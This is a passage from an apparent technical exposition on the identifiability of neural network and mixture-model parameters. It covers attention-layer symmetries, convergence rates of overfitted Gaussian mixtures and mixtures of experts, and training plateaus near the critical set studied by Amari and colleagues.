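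*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* gives a general condition for networks without biases. If a two-layer network has d₀ inputs, d₁ hidden units and d₂ outputs, with d₀ and d₁ at least 2, its weights are unique up to reordering and rescaling, at almost all values, whenever

r ≥ (2d₁ − min(d₂, d₁)) / (min(d₁, d₀) − 1).

In the example the right-hand side is (4 − 1)/1 = 3. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary.

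The paper's main theorem reduces the identifiability of deep networks to that of two-layer ones. Each pair of consecutive layers is treated as a separate network with as many inputs as the narrowest layer up to that point. If only finitely many essentially different parameter settings give the same function in each of these small networks, the same is true of the deep network. When layers never get wider from input to output, squaring activations are enough, except that a network with a single output needs a power of at least 3 in its last hidden layer. The proof treats the weights as the factors of a tensor, a many-dimensional array of numbers, and uses known theorems about when such factors are unique.

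### Attention layers and transformers

An attention layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, after some linear maps. For one head, let W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O be the query, key, value and output matrices, each with one row per dimension of the model and one column per dimension of the head. The score that token x gives to token y is

(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = x(W_QW_Kᵀ)yᵀ,

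and each token that the head attends to contributes its vector times W_VW_Oᵀ. Only these two products affect the output. Besides the invertible matrix between W_Q and W_Kᵀ, one can therefore insert another, with its inverse, between W_V and W_Oᵀ.

In a model of width 768 with heads of size 64, each of a head's four matrices has 768 × 64 = 49,152 weights, or 196,608 per head. The two invertible matrices have 4,096 free entries each, so without biases or rotary position encoding, 8,192 directions per head are redundant, or about 4%. As a check, the 768 × 768 matrices of rank 64 form a space of dimension 64 × (2 × 768 − 64) = 94,208, and two such matrices account for the remaining 188,416.

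Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, state a 2025 theorem that a single attention layer has no other symmetries except reordering its heads. The theorem requires that all the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) explains the second requirement. Heads with the same query-key product compute the same attention weights, so adding their value maps merges them into one head. Heads with different products are linearly independent, so they cannot cancel one another.

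Common design choices change the count:

- **Rotary position encoding.** This method rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, and the inserted matrix must be compatible with every such rotation. Tran and colleagues prove that it can then only rotate and scale the coordinates in pairs. For a head of size 64, this reduces the query-key freedom from 4,096 dimensions to 64 and leaves the value-output freedom at 4,096. Sinusoidal encoding, which only adds a fixed vector to each token, changes nothing.
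- **The number of heads.** Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that a fraction 1/(2H) of the query and key weights is redundant when H heads divide the model's width equally. This is half with one head and about 4% with twelve. Morrow suggests that this may partly explain why multiple heads work well, but acknowledges that changing the number of heads also changes which functions the layer can compute.
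- **Biases.** Morrow also shows that some biases have no effect. Without rotary encoding, for example, a constant vector added to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, and the softmax function that turns scores into weights cancels it.
- **Shared keys and values.** In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that the scaling symmetry then applies to a whole group at once. The same is true of the invertible matrices, so four query heads in one group have 8,192 redundant directions between them instead of 32,768.

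The feed-forward blocks of a transformer have symmetries too. In the SwiGLU blocks of Llama-style models, one matrix computes the input to a gate and another computes the signal that the gate multiplies. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that one can rescale this signal before the gate multiplies it and undo the rescaling in the output matrix.

Stacked attention layers are harder to analyse. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* still listed the identifiability of deep non-linear attention as an open problem. In October, *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) solved it for softmax attention with one head per layer and no masks or skip connections. For almost all weights, the network's function determines the combined value map of the whole stack and each layer's score matrix, expressed in the coordinates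 of the original input. It does not determine the separate value matrices, because only their product affects the output.

The proof starts with inputs made of identical tokens. Averaging identical vectors leaves them unchanged, so the output gives the combined value map directly. The proof then moves the tokens apart by a small amount ε. The first softmax layer shifts their mean by an amount of order ε² and shrinks the distance between them to order ε³. The second layer therefore affects the mean only at order ε⁶, and the third at order ε¹⁸. Because the layers' effects appear at different orders, one can find the first layer's scores, subtract its exact effect, and repeat for the next layer.

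The exceptions arise when a layer makes all tokens equal, for instance when its score matrix is zero. All later score matrices are then arbitrary and cannot be recovered from any input. Even outside these exceptions, recovery can require very high precision. In one test, Konda treated every weight as known except the final layer's query and key factor, a single number. Noise with a standard deviation of 1.57 × 10⁻¹⁰ caused a 0.5% error in this number, and a thousand times as much noise caused a 131% error.

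Practical transformers also have skip connections, normalisation and feed-forward blocks, and Tran and colleagues know of no complete description of the symmetries across the layers of such deep models. They do cite one symmetry of the whole network, which exists when the normalisation is RMSNorm. One can rotate the vector space shared by all the layers and adjust every layer to match, without changing the network's output. At width 768, the set of such rotations has 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 dimensions.

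### Mixtures

Henry Teicher proved in 1963 that relabelling the components is the only ambiguity in finite mixtures of normal distributions if the components are distinct and all the proportions are positive, conditions that exclude the critical set.

In 1968, Sidney Yakowitz and John Spragins showed that finite mixtures of distributions from any family are identifiable up to relabelling exactly when the distributions in the family are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of different members is zero unless all the weights are zero. If two different mixtures have the same distribution, subtracting one from the other gives a weighted sum that equals zero, with weights that are not all zero. Conversely, if such a sum exists, moving its negative terms to the other side and rescaling gives two different mixtures with the same distribution.

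Normal distributions pass this test because of their tails. Far enough to the right, the component with the largest variance has a much higher density than all the others. If several components share that variance, the one with the largest mean has the highest density. The other terms in the sum cannot cancel it, so its weight must be zero. The same argument then applies to each remaining component in turn. Uniform distributions fail because the uniform distribution between 0 and 2 is an equal mixture of the uniform distributions between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2.

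The parameters of a mixture of Bernoulli variables, which take only the values 0 and 1, cannot be recovered. Suppose two groups make up proportions v and 1 − v of a population, and their members answer yes with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If each person answers one question, the data determine only the overall probability of a yes, vp₁ + (1 − v)p₂. When the groups are the same size, this probability is 0.5 whether p₁ and p₂ are 0.2 and 0.8 or 0.4 and 0.6.

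Repeated measurements of the same person can solve this problem. If each person answers n times independently, with the same probability of yes each time, the number of yes answers has n + 1 possible values. Their probabilities provide n independent numbers, while k groups have 2k − 1 parameters. At least 2k − 1 answers per person are therefore necessary, and that many are sufficient, so two groups need three answers. With only two answers, an equal mixture of people at 0.2 and 0.8 gives the same distribution as a mixture with 36% of people at 0.9 and 64% at 0.275, since both give two yes answers with probability 0.34. A third answer separates them, because the probability of three yes answers is 0.260 in the first mixture and 0.276 in the second.

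### Learned representations

Many users of a neural network care less about its weights than about its representation, the list of numbers that the network computes from an input just before its final layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that this representation can be nearly unique even though the weights are not. They consider models of the form

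p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the preceding text, f(x) is its representation and g(y) is a vector for the candidate next token y.

Suppose two trained models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give the same probabilities. Dividing the probability of one answer, y_A, by that of another, y_B, removes the denominator, and taking logarithms gives

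(g′(y_A) − g′(y_B))·f′(x) = (g(y_A) − g(y_B))·f(x).

If the representation has M dimensions, M such equations from different pairs of answers combine into one equation with a matrix times a representation on each side. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every x. The two networks' representations then differ only by a linear map, even if their weights or architectures are different.

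The requirement that the matrices be invertible, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition, needs at least M + 1 possible answers. A language model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has enough, but an image classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional representation has too few, because its probabilities depend on at most nine directions of that representation. The theorem also assumes identical probabilities, which two separate training runs never quite produce. In their experiments, representations from different runs came closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training.

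A linear map preserves whatever a linear classifier can extract from the representation, but not the individual coordinates. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* treats this freedom, where it exists, as a good reason not to interpret single units. A network with a unit that responds to a particular face may be exactly equivalent to a network with no such unit.

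## What happens to estimates when parameters are not identifiable?

In a regular model, when the number of observations n is large, the errors of the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) approximately follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance G⁻¹/n, where G is the Fisher information matrix. By the Cramér–Rao theorem, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller covariance. Both results use the inverse of G, which does not exist on the critical set.

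### Where the regular argument breaks

Write S for the gradient of the log-likelihood of the whole sample. At the true value θ₀ it has mean zero and covariance nG, and at the MLE θ̂ it equals zero. A first-order expansion connects the two points:

0 ≈ S(θ₀) − nG(θ̂ − θ₀).

Multiplying by G⁻¹/n gives θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ G⁻¹S(θ₀)/n, which has covariance G⁻¹/n. But if G has a flat direction α, meaning αᵀGα = 0, the component of S along α is zero in practically every sample, and the equation along α reduces to 0 = 0. The error in that direction then depends on the higher-order terms the expansion left out. If α runs along a set of equivalent parameters, those terms vanish too, and the data put no limit on the error.

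The Cramér–Rao bound fails for a related reason. An unbiased estimator T of a single parameter θ has mean θ for every θ, and differentiating this mean with respect to θ shows that the covariance of T and the score S is 1. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and S has variance nG, so the variance of T is at least 1/(nG). If G = 0, however, S is zero and its covariance with T cannot be 1, so there is no unbiased estimator with finite variance for the bound to apply to.

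This can happen even when the parameter is identifiable. In the earlier example of a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean θ³, the MLE is the cube root of the sample mean. If the true θ is zero, the sample mean has a standard error of n^(−1/2), so θ̂ is typically about n^(−1/6) in size. With 10,000 observations, that is about 0.2, while the error in the sample mean is about 0.01. The distribution of θ̂ has two humps, one on each side of zero, and its density at the true value is zero.

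### What still converges

Richard Redner proved in 1981 that, under standard conditions, the maximum likelihood estimate of a non-identifiable model approaches the set of parameters that produce the true distribution. The estimated distribution therefore still converges to the true one. For mixtures of normal distributions, *Optimal transport based theory for latent structured models* (Nguyen and Wei, 2026) gives nearly the usual rate of convergence. With sample size n, the Hellinger distance between the estimated and true densities is of order n^(−1/2) times a power of log n.

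Estimates need not converge to one point within the set of equivalent parameters, even as the data grow. In the model y = abx + ε with a true product ab of 2, two analysts who fit the same million observations from different starting points may report values of (a, b) near (1, 2) and (4, ½).

Estimates of the product ab will agree, because ab is an identifiable function of the parameters, meaning it is constant on every equivalence class. The variance of the estimate is about 1/(nE[x²]), the same as if the analyst had written the model with a single slope.

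### Training and generalisation error on a cone

Amari and Ozeki introduced a toy model in 2001 in which one can calculate exactly what happens at a singular point. Each observation is a point in three-dimensional space, with independent standard normal noise in each coordinate around the mean

μ = ξ(1, c cos θ, c sin θ)/√(1 + c²).

As ξ and θ vary, the mean covers the surface of a double cone. The size of ξ is the distance from the apex, θ is the angle around the axis, and the constant c sets the width of the cone. At the apex, where ξ = 0, every θ gives the same distribution. The one-unit tanh network has a similar cone structure around its critical set.

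Suppose the true mean is at the apex. The sample mean is then pure noise, with a standard error of 1/√n in each coordinate, and the MLE is the point on the cone nearest to it. The estimate of ξ therefore approaches zero at the usual 1/√n rate. The estimate of θ is the direction of the noise around the axis, so it is uniformly distributed over the circle however large n is.

The fitted distribution is close to the true one all the same. Its generalisation error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, is ½ξ̂². The corresponding training error is the average over the sample of the true log-density minus the fitted one, and it equals −½ξ̂². It is negative because the MLE fits the sample better than the truth does. (Multiplied by −2n, it is the likelihood-ratio statistic used in hypothesis tests.)

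In a regular model with k parameters, these errors average k/(2n) and −k/(2n). One might expect the symmetry between them to disappear at a singular point, but Amari and colleagues proved that it survives for the MLE. Only the size of the errors changes. For the cone in three dimensions, k is replaced by

(1 + 2c + 2c²)/(1 + c²).

This is 2.5 at c = 1, so the errors are a quarter larger than in a regular model with two parameters. At c = 0.1 it is only 1.2, since such a narrow cone is almost a line. In a higher-dimensional version with 101 parameters and c = 1, the value is about 59. We therefore can no longer predict how much the MLE will overfit from the number of parameters alone. The symmetry fails for Bayesian predictions, whose errors also depend on the prior.

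### Slow rates in overfitted mixtures

The estimate of the cone's angle never converges, whereas estimates of other parameters do converge at a singular point, but very slowly. For example, suppose the data come from a standard normal distribution, and an analyst fits a mixture of two equally weighted normal components with variance 1 and means −u/2 and u/2. The true separation u is zero. Changing the sign of u leaves the mixture unchanged, so the density depends on u only through u².

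The variance of the mixture is 1 + u²/4, so the average of x² − 1 estimates u²/4. Nguyen and Wei call such quantities estimable because they equal the mean of something computable from each observation. The average has a standard error of √(2/n), so the error in u² is of order n^(−1/2). The error in u is the square root of the error in u², so it is of order n^(−1/4).

With 10,000 observations, and ignoring constants, the error is 0.1 instead of the 0.01 expected for a regular parameter. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. With the constants included, u² has a standard error of 0.057. The best-fitting separation is zero in the roughly half of samples where the average of x² is below 1, and typically about 0.2 in the rest.

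The best possible local minimax rate for an overfitted mixture with e extra components is n^(−1/(4e + 2)). A local minimax rate describes the worst error over all true mixtures near a given simpler one. In 1995, Jiahua Chen concluded that this rate was n^(−1/4) under suitable conditions, however many extra components the model had. *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation* (Heinrich and Kahn, 2015) corrected this result, because Chen's proof had overlooked that several components can converge to the same point.

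One of their examples shows why the rate is slower once the weights are unknown. Consider two mixtures whose components all have variance 1:

- Half the population is centred at −2h and half at 2h.
- Four fifths are centred at −h and one fifth at 4h.

Both mixtures have mean 0 and variance 1 + 4h², so they first differ in the third moment, which is 0 in one and 12h³ in the other. Sampling error in the third moment is of order n^(−1/2), so no test can reliably separate the two mixtures when h is much smaller than n^(−1/6). With h = 0.1, the third moments differ by 0.012, but the standard error with 10,000 observations is about 0.024, so the analyst cannot tell whether the population divides equally or four to one. *On the Geometry of Separation in Finite Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) makes the more general point that very different sets of components can produce nearly the same density.

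Chen's n^(−1/4) rate still holds in a weaker, pointwise sense: an overfitted model recovers the components at this rate if the true mixture stays fixed while n grows. The constant in front of the rate depends on the true mixture. *Uniform Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) explains that a pointwise rate gives no bound on the worst case, because nothing limits how large the constant may become. Several later papers had relied on Chen's lemma. Heinrich and Kahn checked two of them and found that their main results still hold, because they need only the pointwise version.

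Estimating the number of components first gives a pointwise rate of n^(−1/2). Heinrich and Kahn choose the smallest number that fits the data to within roughly the sampling error, then estimate the components of that smaller model. This does not improve the worst-case rate, because no procedure can reliably count components that nearly coincide.

### When the variances are unknown as well

Estimation is even slower when each normal component has its own unknown variance. In *Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types*, Ho and Nguyen (2015) trace this to the fact that the second derivative of a normal density with respect to its mean is twice its first derivative with respect to its variance. Moving two components apart widens the mixture, and reducing their variances cancels the widening.

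For example, an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −h and h, each with variance 1 − h², has mean 0, variance 1 and no skewness, like the standard normal. The fourth moment is the first to differ, at 3 − 2h⁴ instead of 3. Because this difference is of order h⁴, an analyst with n observations can detect the separation only when h is at least of order n^(−1/8). With h = 0.3, the fourth moments differ by 0.016, but the sampling error with 10,000 observations is at least 0.05.

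A mixture with more components can match more moments of a single normal distribution. Ho and Nguyen expressed the question of how many as a system of polynomial equations, solved it for one and two extra components, and conjectured the general answer. Zhang and Zhang (2026) proved the conjecture in *Solving the Ho–Nguyen Conjecture for Gaussian Mixtures*, showing that M different components can match the first 2M − 1 moments but not the first 2M.

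The proof of the second part relies on counting sign changes. Subtracting the single normal density from the mixture gives a combination of M + 1 normal densities, which changes sign at most 2M times. A non-zero continuous function whose moments up to order 2M are all zero must change sign at least 2M + 1 times. This difference must therefore be zero everywhere, which is possible only if all M components coincide with the single distribution.

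The MLE with M − 1 extra components therefore converges at the pointwise rate n^(−1/(4M)), up to a logarithmic factor. With three or more extra components, the theorem also requires a minimum weight for every fitted component, and nobody knows whether this condition is necessary.

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so its errors are only orders of magnitude.

| Mixture | Rate | Error at n = 10,000 | Data needed to halve the error |
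|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number of components | n^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 4 times |
| Extra components, known variance, fixed truth | n^(−1/4) | 0.10 | 16 times |
| One extra component, known variance, worst case nearby | n^(−1/6) | 0.22 | 64 times |
| Two extra components, known variance, worst case nearby | n^(−1/10) | 0.40 | 1,024 times |
| One extra component, unknown variances, fixed truth | n^(−1/8) | 0.32 | 256 times |
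| Two extra components, unknown variances, fixed truth | n^(−1/12) | 0.46 | 4,096 times |

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts is a weighted mixture of output distributions, each supplied by a submodel called an expert. A gate sets the weights based on the input. Many of these models use a softmax gate, which gives each expert a score and makes its weight proportional to the exponential of the score.

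*On Bayesian Softmax-Gated Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) derives two convergence rates for experts that meet a strong identifiability condition. With n observations, the error is of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithms, when a single fitted expert represents a true one, and of order n^(−1/4) when several fitted experts share a true one. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes about 100 observations at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. *Rethinking Multinomial Logistic Mixture of Experts with Sigmoid Gating Function* (2026) reports the same two rates for a classification model with a different gate.

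Some estimates converge more slowly than any power of the sample size n. *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention* (2026) treats the attention layers of transformers as a hierarchical mixture of experts and finds that reaching an error of ε may require about exp(ε^(−1/λ)) observations, for some positive constant λ. If λ were 1, reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the requirement from about 22,000 observations to 485 million. Applying a nonlinear function to the values or to the attention output removes this exponential requirement.

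A mixture-of-experts model can predict accurately long before the parameters of its experts are estimated accurately. According to *Fast Model Selection and Stable Optimization for Softmax-Gated Multinomial-Logistic Mixture of Experts* (2026), the estimated distribution of the output can converge at a rate of nearly n^(−1/2) while the model's parameters converge more slowly. Interpreting an expert as a real subgroup can therefore require far more data than prediction does.

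The rates for softmax gates need a further check. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the weights unchanged, and *Dendrograms of Mixing Measures for Softmax-Gated Gaussian Mixture of Experts* (2025) notes that any measure of parameter error must allow for this. Zhang and Zhang found another symmetry that some published theorems had missed. Suppose two experts have scores −x and x, and each is replaced by two copies, one with the original score and one with x/4 added. This multiplies each expert's total exponential, and the sum over all experts, by 1 + e^(x/4). The factor cancels, so every prediction stays the same.

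The error measure in a 2023 theorem about such models nevertheless assigns this fit an error of 1/1024. More data cannot rule out the fit, so they cannot guarantee that the error shrinks to zero. Zhang and Zhang found the same defect in a 2025 analysis of models like DeepSeek's. The rates may still hold if the error measure treats such copies as equivalent, or if the model excludes them. Until someone checks this for the other softmax results, their rates for the gate's parameters are less secure than those for ordinary mixtures.

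### True values near the critical set

True parameters rarely lie exactly on the critical set. In the cone model and the two-component mixture, G is invertible outside this set, and the regular theory applies once the sample is large enough. The required sample size grows rapidly as the true parameter approaches the set.

On the cone with c = 1, the standard error of the angle is √2/(ξ√n). With ξ = 0.1 and 10,000 observations, this is 0.14 radians, or 8 degrees. With 100 observations the formula gives 81 degrees, which is barely meaningful as a standard error for an angle. The noise in the sample mean is then as large as ξ, and the estimate behaves much as it does at the apex.

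The equal mixture shows the same change. Suppose the true separation is u = 0.2, so u² = 0.04. With 10,000 observations, the standard error of u² is 0.057, and the analyst cannot tell the mixture from a single normal distribution. With a million observations, the standard error falls to 0.0057, so u² is seven standard errors from zero, and the estimate of u is approximately normal with a standard error of 0.014.

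A sample large enough to estimate one parameter can be too small to estimate another. If the weight is also unknown, a million observations are too few to estimate it. The weight affects the shape of the mixture mainly through its skewness, which is proportional to u³. Near equal weights, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 4.9/(u³√n). Here that is 0.6, which makes the estimate useless because a weight must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 150 million observations.

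A similar problem arises when engineers add a trainable expert to a frozen, pre-trained one. *Improving Minimax Estimation Rates for Contaminated Mixture of Multinomial Logistic Experts* (2026) finds that, if the two experts have the same form, the accuracy of the estimates depends on how much the new expert differs from the old one.

Heinrich and Kahn calculate that if three components lie within a distance δ of each other, estimating them to within δ takes about δ^(−10) observations. Bringing the components ten times closer together therefore requires ten billion times as many observations. They advise experimenters to choose measurements that keep the peaks far apart, for example by using different markers, even if they get far fewer data points.

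## Why does training slow down near non-identifiable parameters?

Most training algorithms follow the gradient of the loss, and the gradient is tiny in any direction where moving the parameters hardly changes the model's output. Such directions exist all around the critical set. Amari and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that the set can therefore slow training even when the true parameters are far from it, because the path from the starting values may pass near it.

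Amari, Ozeki and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamics of Learning in MLP*, followed this path in detail for a network with two hidden units,

y = v₁φ(w₁·x) + v₂φ(w₂·x) + ε.

Here φ is the error function, an S-shaped curve much like tanh, and the inputs have a standard normal distribution. A second network with fixed weights, the teacher, supplies the correct outputs. Each training step uses one example and moves the parameters slightly down the gradient of the squared error. The analysis follows the average of these steps.

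### Fast and slow coordinates

When w₁ = w₂, the two hidden units do the work of one, and only the sum v₁ + v₂ matters. To study the neighbourhood of such points, Amari and colleagues replace the original parameters with four others:

- v = v₁ + v₂, the total outgoing weight;
- w = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂)/v, the weighted average of the incoming weights;
- u = w₂ − w₁, the gap between the two units;
- z = (v₂ − v₁)/v, which measures how unequally the units share the outgoing weight.

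For example, if v₁ = 0.1 and v₂ = 0.9, then v = 1 and z = 0.8. z lies between −1 and 1 when the two outgoing weights have the same sign, and outside that range when their signs differ. The two units are equivalent to a single unit with weights w and v along the line u = 0, where z can take any value, and on the two walls z = 1 and z = −1, where one unit's outgoing weight is zero and u can take any value.

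For small u, the network's mean output is

f = vφ(w·x) + (v/8)(1 − z²)φ″(w·x)(u·x)² + terms of order |u|³.

The coordinates w and v affect the output directly. The gradient along them has an ordinary size, and they soon settle at w̃ and ṽ, the best fit that one hidden unit can achieve. The gap u enters only through its square and higher powers, and z matters only when u is not zero. The gradient is therefore proportional to |u| in the direction of u and to |u|² in the direction of z, so both coordinates move slowly when the units nearly coincide. Once w and v have settled, the equations of motion are

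u̇ = (η/2)ṽ(1 − z²)Hu,

ż = −(η/4ṽ) z(z² + 3) uᵀHu,

where η is the learning rate and H is the average of eφ″(w̃·x)xxᵀ, with e standing for the remaining error. Holding w and v exactly at their settled values is an approximation, which Amari and colleagues justify with earlier simulations.

### A true network on the critical set

Suppose the teacher has only one hidden unit. The two-unit network is then overfitted, and every point on the line and the walls is a perfect solution. Apart from noise, any remaining error comes from the gap between the units and is of order |u|². H is an average of this error, so it is also of order |u|², and the equation for u̇ gives a speed of order |u|³.

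With one input, the equation u̇ = −u³ illustrates this. Under it, 1/u² grows by 2 in every unit of time, so u takes (10,000 − 100)/2 = 4,950 time units to fall from 0.1 to 0.01. Under u̇ = −u, the usual law near a well-behaved minimum, the same fall takes 2.3. The next tenfold reduction takes another 2.3 units under the usual law and 495,000 under the cubic one. The loss is proportional to u⁴, so it falls faster than u, roughly as 1/t², but this is still far slower than exponential decay.

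Noise in a finite dataset changes where the slow approach ends. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, fitted a two-unit tanh network to 100 points from the function 2 tanh(x) and ran gradient descent for two million steps. Without noise, the parameters passed a plateau and then moved slowly towards the true function. When the outputs contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, the early path was almost the same, and the training loss again became nearly flat close to the true function, but the parameters then drifted away to a solution that fitted the noise. They prove that, with noisy data, a setting that reproduces the true function is almost never a stationary point of the training loss. Stopping during the second slow stretch may therefore give a better function than training to convergence.

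### A true network elsewhere

If the teacher needs two hidden units, the best single-unit fit leaves a nonzero error, and H no longer approaches zero as u shrinks. With one input, u and H are scalars, and the gap shrinks if ṽH(1 − z²) is negative and grows if it is positive.

Amari and colleagues argue that ṽH is negative in many cases, because w̃ and ṽ minimise the loss of a single unit. This sign is not guaranteed, since being at a minimum only implies that −ṽH plus another positive term is positive. When ṽH is negative, the line u = 0 attracts the parameters if the outgoing weights have the same sign and repels them if the signs are opposite. Mathematicians call such a set a Milnor attractor. Parameters that start within some region of positive volume converge to it, although other points arbitrarily close to it move away.

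One can find out which starting points it captures by dividing the equation for u̇ by the equation for ż. Time, the learning rate and H all cancel, and the paths are the curves

|u|² = (4/3)ṽ² log[(z² + 3)²/|z|] + c,

with a different constant c for each path. Take v₁ = 0.1 and v₂ = 0.9 again, with ṽ = 1 and ṽH negative, so that z moves up from 0.8. If the gap is below about 0.21, the path ends on the line before z reaches 1. If it is larger, the path crosses the wall at z = 1, where v₁ passes through zero and changes sign, and the two units then separate.

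On the line, the average motion stops because z has no effect when u = 0. Only the randomness of individual examples still shifts z, and this effect is weak when u is small. The loss stays close to the best value that one unit can achieve, which produces a plateau in the learning curve. Eventually z may drift past 1 or −1, and then the gap begins to grow and the loss drops.

With several inputs, H is a matrix and can have eigenvalues of both signs. When it does, u always grows in some direction, so no part of the line is attracting and the parameters leave without settling there.

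### How a smaller network's minimum becomes a line

The line u = 0 illustrates a more general theorem that Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari proved in 2000. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem, which starts from a network at a critical point, where every gradient is zero. If we replace one of the network's hidden units with two copies, and give them the shares γ and 1 − γ of the original outgoing weight, the larger network is also at a critical point for every value of γ.

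The reason is short. The output has not changed, so neither have the errors. The gradient for each copy's outgoing weight equals the gradient in the smaller network, which is zero. The gradient for its incoming weights equals the old gradient times the copy's share, which is also zero. A minimum of the smaller network has therefore become a whole line of critical points with the same loss. In the two-unit example, the second unit's share is (1 + z)/2, so shares between 0 and 1 correspond to |z| < 1. Depending on a matrix that plays the role of H, the line either contains a segment of local minima bounded by saddles, or consists of saddles throughout. (A saddle is a critical point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.)

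Martinelli and colleagues tested how often training ends on an attracting segment. They trained networks of one to five hidden units, with two inputs, one output and no biases, from many random starting points. In 10% to 30% of the runs, two units finished with identical incoming weights. Training followed the exact gradient on the full dataset, so no randomness could push the parameters along the segment and off its end. Adding biases eliminated almost all the attracting segments.

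They also found a slow region that survives the addition of biases. In these "channels to infinity", the incoming weights of two units approach each other while their outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions. In the coordinates above, u tends to zero and |z| to infinity. The two large contributions nearly cancel, and what remains is proportional to

[φ((w + δ)·x) − φ((w − δ)·x)] / |δ|,

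where 2δ is the gap between the units. As δ shrinks, this approaches a derivative of φ(w·x), a function that two ordinary units can approximate but never compute exactly. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the network seems to have reached a flat minimum. Training reached such channels with substantial probability on every dataset that Martinelli and colleagues tried, and more often when the target function was rough. The final losses resembled those at ordinary minima, so a channel need not be a bad place to stop.

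### The natural gradient

The natural gradient method multiplies the ordinary gradient by G⁻¹, the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, and so measures steps by how much they change the output distribution. Near the critical set, a large change in the parameters produces only a small change in the distribution, so the method takes larger steps.

The cubic example shows the effect in one dimension. The rule u̇ = −u³ is gradient descent on the loss u⁴/4, which arises if the model's mean output is u²/√2 and the true mean is zero. The Fisher information is the squared derivative of the mean, or 2u². Dividing −u³ by this gives

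u̇ = −u/2,

and the fall from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 4.6 time units instead of 4,950.

For the two-unit network, Amari and colleagues use the coordinates

τ = (1 − z²)|u|², σ = z(1 − z²)|u|³,

together with the direction of u. The line and both walls all collapse to the single point τ = σ = 0. For small u and a fixed direction, the output is a linear function of τ and σ, as in ordinary regression. With small steps, the natural gradient follows the same path of distributions in any coordinates, so one can read off its behaviour here. If the true network lies on the critical set, τ and σ both decay as e^(−ηt). If it lies elsewhere, the parameters pass through the critical set at a finite speed, provided that a certain matrix of averages is invertible. The Milnor attractor has disappeared. Amari and colleagues also reproduce a simulation from 2000 in which ordinary gradient descent stalled on plateaus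 and an adaptive version of the natural gradient did not.

The main drawback is the computation and memory required, since G has a row and a column for every parameter. For a million parameters, G has 10¹² entries, and inverting it by a standard method takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Close to the critical set, G⁻¹ also magnifies any error in the estimated gradient.

The unit-wise natural gradient reduces computation by keeping only the entries of G that relate two weights entering the same unit. For a layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each, this leaves 1,000 separate blocks with a billion entries in total, which take about 10¹² operations to invert. Amari and colleagues calculate that this method still speeds up movement in the z direction near the critical set. Keeping only the diagonal of G would take even less computation, but they report that it does not work well. This is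 probably partly because z changes when v₁ rises and v₂ falls by the same amount. Each weight affects the output on its own, but their effects cancel, and only the entry of G that relates the two weights captures this.

### Networks with several outputs

The attracting part of the critical set depends on the network having only one output. In that case, the weighted average w captures every first-order effect of the gap u. If the network has two outputs, each has its own pair of outgoing weights and hence its own value of z. Unless z₁ = z₂, no single weighted average captures the first-order effects on both outputs, so a first-order effect of u remains and the gradient at u = 0 is no longer zero.

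This happens because the best single-unit fit is a compromise between the outputs. A larger w may reduce the errors in the first output while a smaller one reduces those in the second, and w settles where the two effects cancel. But if the first hidden unit contributes mainly to the first output and the second mainly to the second, the gradient moves the two units' weights apart. Amari and colleagues conclude that the parameters pass through the critical set at a finite speed.

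The result is compatible with the theorem on copied units. Copies that take the same share of every outgoing weight have z₁ = z₂, and such points are still critical. Near them, the loss contains the product of u and z₁ − z₂. This product is negative for some combination of signs, so the loss can always fall, and the points are saddles with no attracting region around them. But if the second output is a multiple of the first, the network effectively has one output and the attractor returns.

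Plateaus still occur, however. Amari and colleagues simulated a network with 1,000 inputs and two hidden units as it learned from a teacher network of the same shape. With one output, the incoming weights of the two units became closely aligned for roughly the first 2,000 steps, and the loss stayed on a plateau. With two outputs, the alignment did not increase, but the plateau became only slightly milder. No unit's outgoing weights shrank to zero in either case, so the walls were not responsible. Amari and colleagues attribute the plateaus to the many saddles in networks with many parameters, from which the loss falls away very gently. They showed one typical run for each case, so the simulation illustrates the theory but does not measure how much time the extra output saves.

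Their results hold for smooth S-shaped activation functions, and they state that the results do not apply to ReLU.

### From saddle to saddle

Recent work has focused on these remaining plateaus, especially in networks that start with small weights. These networks start near the origin, where all weights are zero, which is a point in the critical set.

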